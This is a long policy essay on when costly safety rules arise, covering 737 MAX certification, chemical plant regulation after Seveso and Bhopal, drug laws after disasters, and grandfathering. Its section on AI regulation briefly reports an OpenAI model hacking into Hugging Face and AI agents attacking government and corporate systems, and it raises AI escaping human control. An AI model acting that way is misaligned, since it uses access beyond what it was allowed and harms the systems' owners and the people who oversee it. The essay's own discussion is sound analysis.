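The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who do this for its aircraft. They handled most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s design that Boeing could update under the design's existing approval. The FAA eventually delegated the flight controls to them as well.

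The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

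Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, the second row of the table above, because it wrongly assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The numerical standard was strict enough, but this mistake kept it from applying. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

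Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

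The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, including compensation to airlines and storage of undelivered aircraft. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and most of that money went to airlines. A second sensor and simulator training would have cost far less. But Boeing's managers weighed the certain cost of these measures against a risk they underestimated, and the FAA relied heavily on their assessment.

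Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it bars companies from pressuring those employees. Aircraft makers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind a critical new feature before delegating approval of that feature. The law also requires the FAA to make applicants clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times, and the agency's 2024 guidance on system failures follows from that requirement.

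Boeing's factories still had problems after the reform. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. The FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month and increased its inspections, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

In July 2026, after reviewing Boeing's production for eight months, the FAA returned to Boeing the authority to certify its own newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). But Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to life*).

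New versions of the MAX have also taken years longer than planned. The FAA approved the largest, the MAX 10, in October after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing had expected to deliver it in 2020. The smallest, the MAX 7, was days from its first delivery on December 4, as Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*. Stricter oversight doesn't account for all of the delay, because some of it came from technical problems, such as a risk of overheating in the engines' anti-ice system.

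### Why light aircraft production collapsed

American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 private and business aircraft in 1978 and about 930 in 1994. Most of the decline was in small piston-engine planes. Cessna stopped making them in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

The makers blamed lawsuits. They said the industry's annual liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s, or about $100,000 for each new aircraft. A small plane can fly for decades, and a maker could be sued over any plane it had ever built. When sales fell, makers had to spread the cost of claims on all their existing planes over fewer new ones, which raised prices and probably reduced sales further.

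But liability can't explain the whole decline. Deliveries had already fallen by about three-quarters by 1982, during a recession with expensive fuel and very high interest rates. Buyers could also choose from many used planes. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally barred lawsuits against makers over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed making small planes, and the industry's annual deliveries recovered to about 2,800 by 2000, but have never reached a quarter of the 1978 level. The law probably helped, though the strong economy of the late 1990s makes it hard to say how much.

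The role of certification costs is even less clear. Cessna's most popular models already had type certificates, so the cost of certifying a new design cannot explain why the company stopped building them, though it may have discouraged new models that would have attracted buyers. A $25 million certification program adds $25,000 to the price of each aircraft if a maker sells 1,000, but $250,000 if it sells 100. Some pilots built their own aircraft from kits, which need no type certificate. In 2025 the FAA widened the category of small aircraft that makers can certify themselves against industry standards.

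Airlines had to buy certified aircraft to stay in business, and could spread the cost across millions of passengers. Private pilots could instead keep an old plane, build one from a kit or give up flying.

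## What did chemical plants have to do after Seveso and Bhopal?

After a dioxin release at Seveso in 1976 and a gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, governments in Europe and the United States made chemical companies work out how their plants could cause a disaster and show how they would prevent one. Companies mostly chose the safety measures themselves. The rules have cost little compared with the industry's sales. The EPA completed the latest expansion of the American rules in 2024, though most of it may never take effect. It would cost about $257 million a year, less than 0.05 percent of American chemical makers' annual sales of more than $600 billion.

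### The two accidents

On July 10, 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan. Workers had stopped a batch partway through and left for the weekend. The mixture kept heating until a safety disc burst, and a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, drifted over nearby towns. More than two weeks passed before the authorities began to evacuate the worst-affected area, where over 700 people lived. Nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease called chloracne.

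Nobody died in the Seveso release itself. Researchers who followed residents for decades found more deaths than expected from cancers of the blood and lymph system, but no clear rise in cancer deaths overall. The long-term death toll is uncertain but probably small.

Bhopal was far worse. On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide used to make pesticide. The reaction heated the tank until a valve gave way and gas spread over the city. None of the plant's equipment for preventing this was working, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005). Staff had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit and turned off the scrubber that neutralized escaping gas. The flare that should have burned off the rest had been out of service for three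 months.

The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259. Broughton puts the number at about 3,800 and cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, but independent investigators disputed this. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million.

The Bhopal plant was losing money, running at a quarter of its capacity and up for sale. Its safety standards were far below those of a sister plant in West Virginia. Local officials knew about the problems but were reluctant to impose costs on a struggling employer.

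### The European directives

The first Seveso directive, in 1982, covered plants that handled more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances. Plant owners had to identify how a major accident could happen and tell the authorities what precautions they had taken. People living nearby had to be told about the danger and what to do in an emergency.

A second directive replaced the first in 1996 and sorted plants into two tiers by how much hazardous material they store. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 metric tons and the upper tier at 25. For methyl isocyanate, the upper tier starts at 150 kilograms, and the tank at Bhopal held roughly 250 times that amount. A lower-tier plant needs a written policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier plant must also prepare emergency plans and submit a safety report, reviewed at least every five years, showing that it has identified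 its major hazards and taken the necessary measures against them.

The authorities must shut down a plant if its precautions are seriously deficient. They must also consider the distance between plants and homes when they approve a new plant, or new housing near an existing one.

The third directive, in 2012, matched the list of substances to the European Union's new system for classifying chemicals and gave the public more information. It also set stricter standards for inspections. Inspectors must visit upper-tier plants every year and lower-tier plants every three years, unless the authorities have assessed the risks at each plant and scheduled visits accordingly. The rules now cover about 12,000 sites, and every revision has kept the main duties.

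### The American rules

Congress first required disclosure. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, companies must tell state and local officials which hazardous chemicals they store, and must report accidental releases immediately. Many factories must also estimate each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release in normal operation, and the EPA publishes the estimates. The law doesn't require companies to store or release less.

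In 1992 OSHA issued a standard on process safety management to protect workers at plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires companies to analyze the hazards of each process, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain equipment and review every significant change before making it. The standard specifies what a company's safety program must contain, but rarely which equipment its plants must use.

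The EPA's risk management rule followed in 1996 and protects people outside the plant. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes its three levels. Program 1 has minimal requirements. It applies to processes that have had no recent accident affecting the surrounding area and whose worst possible release would not reach homes, schools or other public places. Program 3 covers most of the chemical industry, and its accident-prevention requirements are almost identical to OSHA's. Program 2 is a lighter version of Program 3 for simpler processes, often at small businesses. Every plant under the rule must calculate its worst-case release and file a risk management plan with the EPA.

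Neither rule requires a regulator to approve a plant before it starts up. Like car makers, chemical companies are responsible for their own compliance, and inspectors check some of them later.

### A hazard analysis at one plant

Suppose a plant makes a water-treatment chemical from chlorine that arrives in a 90-ton rail car. The EPA's rule covers any company with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in a process, so it covers this one. The company first calculates its worst case, in which the whole car empties within ten minutes and the gas could endanger people more than ten miles away.

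A team then carries out the hazard analysis. The team must include someone who knows how the process runs and someone trained in the method. They divide the process into sections and ask what would happen in each if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed, or the pressure rose. The team finds that if the hose connecting the rail car to the plant broke, an operator would have to close a valve by hand inside the chlorine cloud, so they recommend gas detectors and a valve that closes automatically.

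The company has to respond to the recommendation and document its decision. It can reject the recommendation if it has a good reason, such as another measure that provides enough protection. It must update the analysis at least every five years.

If five people spend ten days on the study and each costs $1,000 a day, the study costs $50,000, or $10,000 a year over the five years until the next one. The detectors and valve might cost $200,000 and last 20 years, or another $10,000 a year. An engineer to manage inspections, training and records could cost $150,000 a year. The total is $170,000 a year, most of it for the engineer. At a plant with annual sales of $100 million, that would be 0.17 percent of sales.

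### What the agencies expect plants to pay

The most useful recent estimates come from the EPA, which expected its 2024 rule to add $257 million a year to plants' costs under the existing program. That averages about $22,000 for each of the 11,510 plants registered in 2023, but most would pay much less because the EPA aimed the expensive requirements at 662 refineries and chemical plants that it considered especially risky. Each of these uses hydrogen fluoride to make gasoline, is within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, or has had a recent accident.

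Those 662 plants had to examine safer technologies, assess whether they were practicable and adopt at least one safety measure. The EPA now estimates the combined cost at $209 million a year, or about $316,000 per plant. The rule's other requirements cost about $4,000 a year for each registered plant.

Even the $316,000 figure is an average of very different costs. Modifying a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit to make it safer, or replacing it, could cost from $50 million to $900 million. Hydrogen fluoride helps turn light gases into a high-octane ingredient of gasoline, and it is lethal at low concentrations. Replacing it would impose a compliance cost but no capability penalty, since drivers would still get the same gasoline.

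### Have accidents become rarer?

Plants in the EPA's program reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of plants fell only slightly, so the rate dropped from about 12 accidents per 1,000 plants to 7. The EPA takes this as evidence that the older rules work and that plants don't need the additional ones.

The decline is real progress, but its cause is unclear. The rules barely changed in practice between 2014 and 2023, so a new requirement can't explain the decline, though better equipment or the closure of old plants might. There is also no good comparison group, because the rules cover every American plant with enough of a listed chemical.

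By contrast, accidents that companies reported to the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates them, rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, according to a watchdog group's analysis in Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. The two series cover different years and use different definitions, so both could be right. Reporting became compulsory only in 2020, so some of the rise may come from companies learning that they had to report.

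Accidents at regulated plants still do considerable damage. Companies in the EPA's program have reported accidents that caused 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage since 2004, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes weakening the rules. The deaths average about five a year, so the case for spending more on prevention depends heavily on avoiding a rare catastrophe.

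### Inherently safer design

Inherently safer design removes a hazard from a process instead of adding protection around it. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz developed the idea in the 1970s and summed it up as "what you don't have, can't leak". A company can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process to make mistakes less likely. The EPA distinguishes inherently safer design from three kinds of protection, all of which the chlorine plant could use.

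| Kind of protection | How it works | Example at the chlorine plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer | Reduces or removes the hazard | Use bleach instead of chlorine gas |
| Passive | Works without power or anyone acting | Put the rail car inside a sealed building |
| Active | Detects a problem and responds | Gas detectors that close a valve |
| Procedural | Relies on people following instructions | A checklist for connecting the hose |

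At Bhopal, all the active safety systems failed at once, but a smaller tank could not have released 40 tons of gas. Large German and Japanese companies would not store methyl isocyanate in big tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. Other manufacturers later made the pesticide produced at Bhopal without methyl isocyanate by combining the ingredients in a different order, though this cost more.

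Despite these advantages, regulators have usually required companies only to consider inherently safer designs. One reason is that a change can move a risk instead of removing it. If the chlorine plant switches to smaller containers, it will need more deliveries, and workers will connect hoses more often. Bleach is safer to store, but another factory has to make it, often from chlorine. Refineries that replace hydrogen fluoride with sulfuric acid need much more acid, which trucks or trains must carry.

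Regulators also know less about each process than the people who run it, and rebuilding a plant costs far more than choosing a safer design at the start. The 2024 rule therefore let the 662 plants choose among an inherently safer design, a passive measure, and an equally protective combination of active and procedural measures.

The EPA now argues that even this was too much. Accidents at the 662 plants caused an average of $278 million in measured damage each year from 2014 to 2023. The safer-technology requirements would have to prevent three-quarters of that damage to pay for themselves, and the agency knows of no evidence that they would. It also says most accidents that affected people or property off site happened at other plants.

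The first argument is stronger than the second. The 662 plants were only 6 percent of the total but had 27 percent of the accidents with offsite effects, so the EPA had aimed the rule fairly well. That high share is partly a result of how the plants were selected, though, because a recent accident was one of the reasons for including a plant.

The cost comparison is sound for ordinary accidents, but ten years of American records include no disaster on the scale of Bhopal. In 2019 a corroded pipe caused explosions at a Philadelphia refinery that released more than 5,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride and did about $750 million in property damage. Investigators said favorable winds spared the adjacent neighborhood. With a different wind, the accident might have changed the EPA's calculation completely.

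Average accident costs aren't enough to decide whether refineries should replace hydrogen fluoride. Recorded accidents at the 43 refineries that use it, including accidents that had nothing to do with the chemical, cost an average of $31.8 million per refinery over ten years. That is less than the lowest estimate for modifying a unit, but six refineries accounted for 89 percent of the total cost. Regulating only those six would be cheaper than regulating all 43, but regulators wouldn't identify the next dangerous refinery until it had an accident.

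### Contra Costa County and New Jersey

Contra Costa County, which has several oil refineries near San Francisco, adopted an industrial safety ordinance in 1998. Refineries and chemical plants there must adopt inherently safer systems to the greatest extent feasible and explain in writing when they decide one isn't feasible. County engineers audit them every three years. The county has reported fewer serious accidents since then, but it has too few plants for this to be strong evidence that the ordinance works.

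The city of Richmond, in the same county, has a similar ordinance, but in 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery there and caused a fire, after which about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. Federal investigators found that Chevron had missed several chances to replace the pipe with a more resistant alloy. The company had been able to carry out the required reviews without seriously considering the safer material. The county and city tightened their ordinances, and in 2017 California began to require its refineries to analyze safer alternatives in more detail.

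New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act soon after Bhopal. Since 2008 the state has required every plant covered by the act to review inherently safer technology, but not to adopt it. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with such requirements were no lower than in the country as a whole. In 2022 the agency decided that New Jersey's data could not support a conclusion either way, because the relevant industries there had at most two accidents a year.

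The clearest change in New Jersey came from the act's coverage threshold. In the late 1980s, several hundred water-treatment plants used enough chlorine to be covered, but by the early 2000s only a few dozen did. Many operators had switched to bleach or other treatments, or reduced their stocks, and so no longer had to comply. The state never ordered them to switch, but it made keeping large amounts of chlorine expensive enough that many chose not to.

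### Which rules have lasted?

The basic American rules from the 1980s and 1990s are still in force, but extensions to them have repeatedly failed to last. In 2013 a fertilizer depot exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people, and President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. The EPA completed its first major expansion of the risk management rule on January 13, 2017, a week before he left office. The expanded rule required refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technologies, and it required plants that had accidents to hire outside auditors.

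The next administration tried to delay the expansion, but a federal appeals court struck down the delay in 2018. The EPA then repealed most of the new accident-prevention requirements in December 2019. According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), many of the key provisions never took effect. The 2024 rule restored and strengthened them but, as with air bags, the deadline for the main requirements, May 2027, fell after a presidential election.

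In February 2026 the EPA proposed to undo most of the 2024 rule. Existing plants would no longer have to study safer technologies or put any in place, and only new processes would need an initial study. Plants would need outside audits after two accidents in five years instead of after one accident, and one option in the proposal would abolish the audits. The EPA expects companies to save between $235 million and $240 million a year, which is more than 90% of the 2024 rule's cost.

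The proposal attracted more attention in May, when two chemical emergencies happened within about a week. One involved an overheating tank of around 7,000 gallons at an aerospace plant in southern California, according to Scientific American's *Back-to-Back Chemical Accidents Raise Alarm over EPA Push to Reduce Oversight*. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The change was still a proposal in late September. Sidley expects lawsuits over the final version, as there have been over each earlier one.

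Although the 2017 and 2024 rules cost little, they were vulnerable because they gave companies years to comply, so opponents could repeal the requirements before anyone had spent much on them. The older rules were harder to remove because companies had already built them into their daily operations and because Congress had ordered OSHA and the EPA to issue them. The agencies' later additions were discretionary.

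The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal program dating from 2007 to protect chemical plants from terrorists, required high-risk plants to assess their weaknesses and carry out a government-approved security plan. Unlike the safety rules, the program would expire unless Congress kept renewing it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul blocked a request to take up the bill in the Senate just before the summer recess, and the program's legal authority expired on July 28.

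MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023) reported that the chemical distributors' association had been pressing Congress to keep the program. Its members had already paid for their security plans, and once the program expired, competitors could avoid that expense.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the program, could no longer inspect plants or make them follow their plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. It could only offer voluntary help and encourage plants to keep their security measures. Four months later, Murray, the agency's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory program for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

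## Does a costly safety mandate need a catastrophe first?

A catastrophe isn't necessary, since Congress passed the 1966 car safety law without one. But several of the most demanding safety laws passed within about two years of a disaster, after similar proposals had failed for years. In the best-known cases, someone had drafted a bill or begun planning a reform before the disaster.

### Focusing events

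Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a policy problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy and others don't. The idea builds on work from the 1980s by John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when people recognize a problem, a solution is ready and the politics are favorable at the same time. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a focusing event can open this "window of opportunity", but its effect varies by period and policy area.

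In ordinary times, the companies that would pay for a safety rule have a strong reason to fight it, while the people it would save don't know who they are. After a disaster, the victims are known and there is often a culprit, so a legislator who opposes the rule risks appearing to defend whoever caused the deaths. But public attention fades quickly and a complicated law takes a long time to write, so supporters who already have a bill are in the best position to use the opportunity.

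Carpenter and Sin (2007) note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars now commonly say new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. This "tragedy narrative" is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation mainly serves the industries it governs. Carpenter and Sin examined the narrative by studying the American drug law of 1938.

### The 1937 elixir

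Under the 1906 drug law, a company could sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement drafted by the Department of Agriculture. To show why a new law was needed, the FDA collected products that were legal under the old one, including a tonic containing radium and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors", according to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 law. Copeland repeatedly amended the bill to win support, but Congress hadn't passed it by the fall of 1937.

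That September, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995). Many were children with sore throats.

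The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the rest of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The agency could seize the drug only because it was mislabeled, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to act. The company's owner said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part".

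The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, used the case to argue for the stalled bill. Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The requirement closely matched the cause of the deaths, since a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison. Even after the deaths, industry and others held up the bill until Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission, not the FDA, the power to regulate drug advertising.

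### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The 1938 law helped the United States avoid most of the next drug disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative, sold in more than 40 countries, that pregnant women also took for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, refused to approve it because there was too little evidence of long-term safety, and she kept refusing despite heavy pressure from the company.

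Merrell had meanwhile distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients as an experimental drug, without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the agency eventually identified 17 U.S. cases of birth defects linked to the drug.

Senator Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. He began with patents and high prices, but witnesses also criticized drug advertising and the poor evidence that many medicines worked. Foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to birth defects by the fall of 1961, yet Kefauver's bill still faced difficulty in Congress the following summer. In July 1962 *The Washington Post* published the story of Kelsey's refusal. Congress passed the amended bill less than three months later, without the price controls.

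The most expensive part of the 1962 law, the requirement to prove efficacy, had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, argue that Congress would almost certainly not have acted without the thalidomide disaster, and that the new requirements would not have prevented the disaster. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 laws examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and notes that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

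These criticisms go a little too far. The 1962 rules on experimental drugs dealt directly with how Americans had been exposed, because they stopped companies from giving an untested drug to thousands of patients without telling the FDA. Researchers soon reproduced the birth defects in rabbits, so animal tests could have caught the problem if someone had chosen the right species.

The efficacy requirement addressed a different but real problem. After reviewing the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, the FDA concluded that about a third were ineffective, while the ratings Peltzman used had suggested fewer than 10 percent. Even so, the requirement, which probably doubled the cost of developing a drug, passed because of a disaster it would not have prevented.

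### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The planes had left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Controllers refused the TWA crew's request to climb to 21,000 feet because the United flight was at that altitude. They then let the TWA crew fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which put the plane at 21,000 feet anyway.

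Both planes were outside controlled airspace in conditions where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. About 18 minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line in the same minute. He did not warn them, and the rules did not require him to.

The accident came after plenty of warning. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* counts 80 midair collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955, though none between two large airliners. Air traffic had more than doubled since World War II, while Congress had cut the budget of the agency that ran air traffic control. In February 1956, four months before the accident, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan improvements. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957.

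Congress still took more than a year to create the agency. According to *Air Law*, two collisions between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other in 1958 added to the pressure. The FAA also credits the coming introduction of jet airliners. The Federal Aviation Act became law on August 23, 1958, and put one agency in charge of the airspace that civilian and military aircraft shared.

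HistoryNet reports that the United States invested nearly $250 million in modernizing air traffic control after the Grand Canyon accident. The government paid for the system, so the case is weaker evidence that a disaster can make companies accept a large cost.

### How well the rules matched the disasters

| Disaster | Law or rule | Years between | Did the rule match the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
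| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Less than 1 | Yes |
| Thalidomide, linked to birth defects in 1961 | Drug Amendments, 1962 | 1 | Partly: rules on experimental drugs did, proof of efficacy did not |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | 2 | Yes |
| Seveso, 1976 | First Seveso directive, 1982 | 6 | Yes |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Community Right-to-Know Act, 1986 | 2 | Partly: it required disclosure, but not prevention |
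| Colgan Air crash, 2009 | Act on pilots' rest and experience, 2010 | 1.5 | Partly: both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours |
| West, Texas, explosion, 2013 | EPA rule, 2017 | 4 | No: it did not cover the chemical that exploded |
| First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | Aircraft certification act, 2020 | 2 | Yes |

The Colgan case suggests that a disaster can also weaken the usual limits on what a safety rule can cost, since the FAA would probably never have adopted the 1,500-hour requirement by choice.

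Every disaster in the table led to a law or rule, so the table can't show how often disasters lead to one. When Campbell asked Congress for a stronger drug law in 1937, he listed earlier deaths from the weight-loss drug dinitrophenol, the rheumatism remedy cinchophen, and medicines containing radium. Those deaths had not been enough to get the bill passed. The 80 midair collisions before 1956 hadn't produced a new aviation agency either. Serious accidents and stalled bills are both common, so some laws would follow a disaster even if disasters had no influence. A fair test would list all serious accidents in an industry and compare how often major rules passed after them and at other times.

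### Laws without disasters, and disasters without lasting rules

Some safety laws have passed without a disaster. Road deaths were high by 1966, but most crashes killed only one or two people and got little national attention. Supporters of the car safety law did have a culprit in General Motors. In March 1966 its president apologized to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, whose book had attacked the industry. Carpenter and Sin mention Nader's work among the events that scholars treat as crises. But if a book can count as a crisis, almost any law will have one behind it, and the theory that safety laws need a crisis predicts very little. No particular crash prompted Congress to order the automatic braking standard in 2021, either.

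A disaster can also fail to produce a lasting rule. The explosion at the fertilizer depot in West, Texas, killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public. It happened two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, which took up much of the country's attention. The depot stored ammonium nitrate, which the EPA's accident-prevention rule did not cover. The agency expanded the rule in 2017 but still left ammonium nitrate out, so the industries it did affect could fairly object that the explosion had nothing to do with them. Within three years the EPA had repealed most of the new prevention requirements, which it could do without Congress's approval.

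Countries can also react differently to the same disaster. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. Japan created a new regulator and kept nearly all its reactors shut for years while it wrote stricter standards. The United States ordered plants to add backup equipment but let them keep running, and Britain continued planning new ones.

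Fukushima gave the German government little new technical evidence about its own reactors. But Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, which the government had weakened only months before the accident. Restoring that policy was much easier than inventing one. As with the American drug bills, the accident mainly helped people who had been arguing for the policy for years.

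### Would an AI disaster bring regulation?

Some people in AI expect governments to impose costly safety rules only after a disaster. The most widely repeated version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. In an interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell said the head of an AI company had told him that no company could leave the race by itself and that only government could stop it. The executive did not expect government to do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and thought such a disaster was "the best we can hope for" because the alternative was a much larger one later.

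Russell has told the story elsewhere, including on a podcast that Gardels quotes in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. He has not named the executive. All the versions depend on Russell's memory of a private conversation, and they don't show how many other company heads agree.

Russell's examples of a disaster on this scale include an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications, and a small engineered pandemic. He thinks each could cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar prediction in November 2026, when he said "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He had in mind an AI-powered attack on energy systems that causes long blackouts or takes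 down the financial system. He thought the world could recover and that the shock would make leaders take notice.

Chernobyl is a discouraging precedent. In 1989 the American nuclear regulator concluded that the accident required no immediate changes to its rules, largely because American reactors had a different design. AI companies could make a similar argument if a disaster involved a foreign competitor's model or a use they already prohibited.

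A more basic objection is that the first serious AI failure might leave nobody able to write new rules. Russell compares building AI more capable than people to putting the whole world on an airplane that never lands. The plane would have to work perfectly forever, without ever having been tested. Congress changed the law after the elixir killed 105 people, but it would have no such opportunity if an AI system permanently escaped human control.

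One reply is that smaller incidents could be enough to prompt costly rules. Neither Seveso nor Three Mile Island caused any known immediate deaths, but both led to demanding rules. The 17 American thalidomide cases were enough to get Congress to act once people understood what had happened abroad. An incident can therefore lead to regulation without killing many people, provided it makes a larger danger easy to imagine.

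AI has already had incidents that might prompt a safety mandate. Gardels describes how an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Landymore mentions other attacks by AI agents on government and corporate systems. Hinton knew about these attacks and still thought only something much worse would get leaders' attention. The 80 midair collisions before the one over the Grand Canyon are a reason to take his view seriously, since people can get used to small accidents.

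Even if a smaller incident did lead to a law, the law might address the wrong danger. After a blackout, the easiest response would be to require better security at power companies, which would do little to make AI systems controllable. Legislators would be more likely to address the larger problem if someone had already drafted a bill for it.

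## Why do new products often face stricter rules than old ones?

Safety laws often exempt existing products or plants from rules that new ones must meet, which is called grandfathering. They do this because owners of existing products will fight the law, while products that nobody has built yet have few defenders. American car safety standards, for example, cover new cars, and owners of older ones never have to add the latest equipment.

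There are also good reasons to treat old products differently. Designing a safety feature into a new plant usually costs less than adding it to a finished one, as utilities learned from nuclear backfits. And an owner who invested under one set of rules can reasonably object when the government changes them.

### Who gains from an exemption

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) adds a political explanation. Established companies may welcome a strict rule that applies only to new plants, because it makes it more expensive for competitors to enter the market. Companies that don't plan to expand gain the most. Legislators like such a rule because it threatens no existing jobs, and people who would have worked at a plant that was never built don't know they lost that chance. Environmental groups often support strict standards for new plants as a sign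 of progress. Owners of existing products can also organize against rules that would apply to them, as California's car owners did in the 1960s when they defeated a plan to make them add pollution controls.

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that Congress also sets different procedures for old and new risks. Regulators set standards for old risks but screen new products before they can be sold.

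| | Standards for old risks | Screening of new risks |
|---|---|---|
| Until the regulator acts | The product stays on sale | The product stays off the market |
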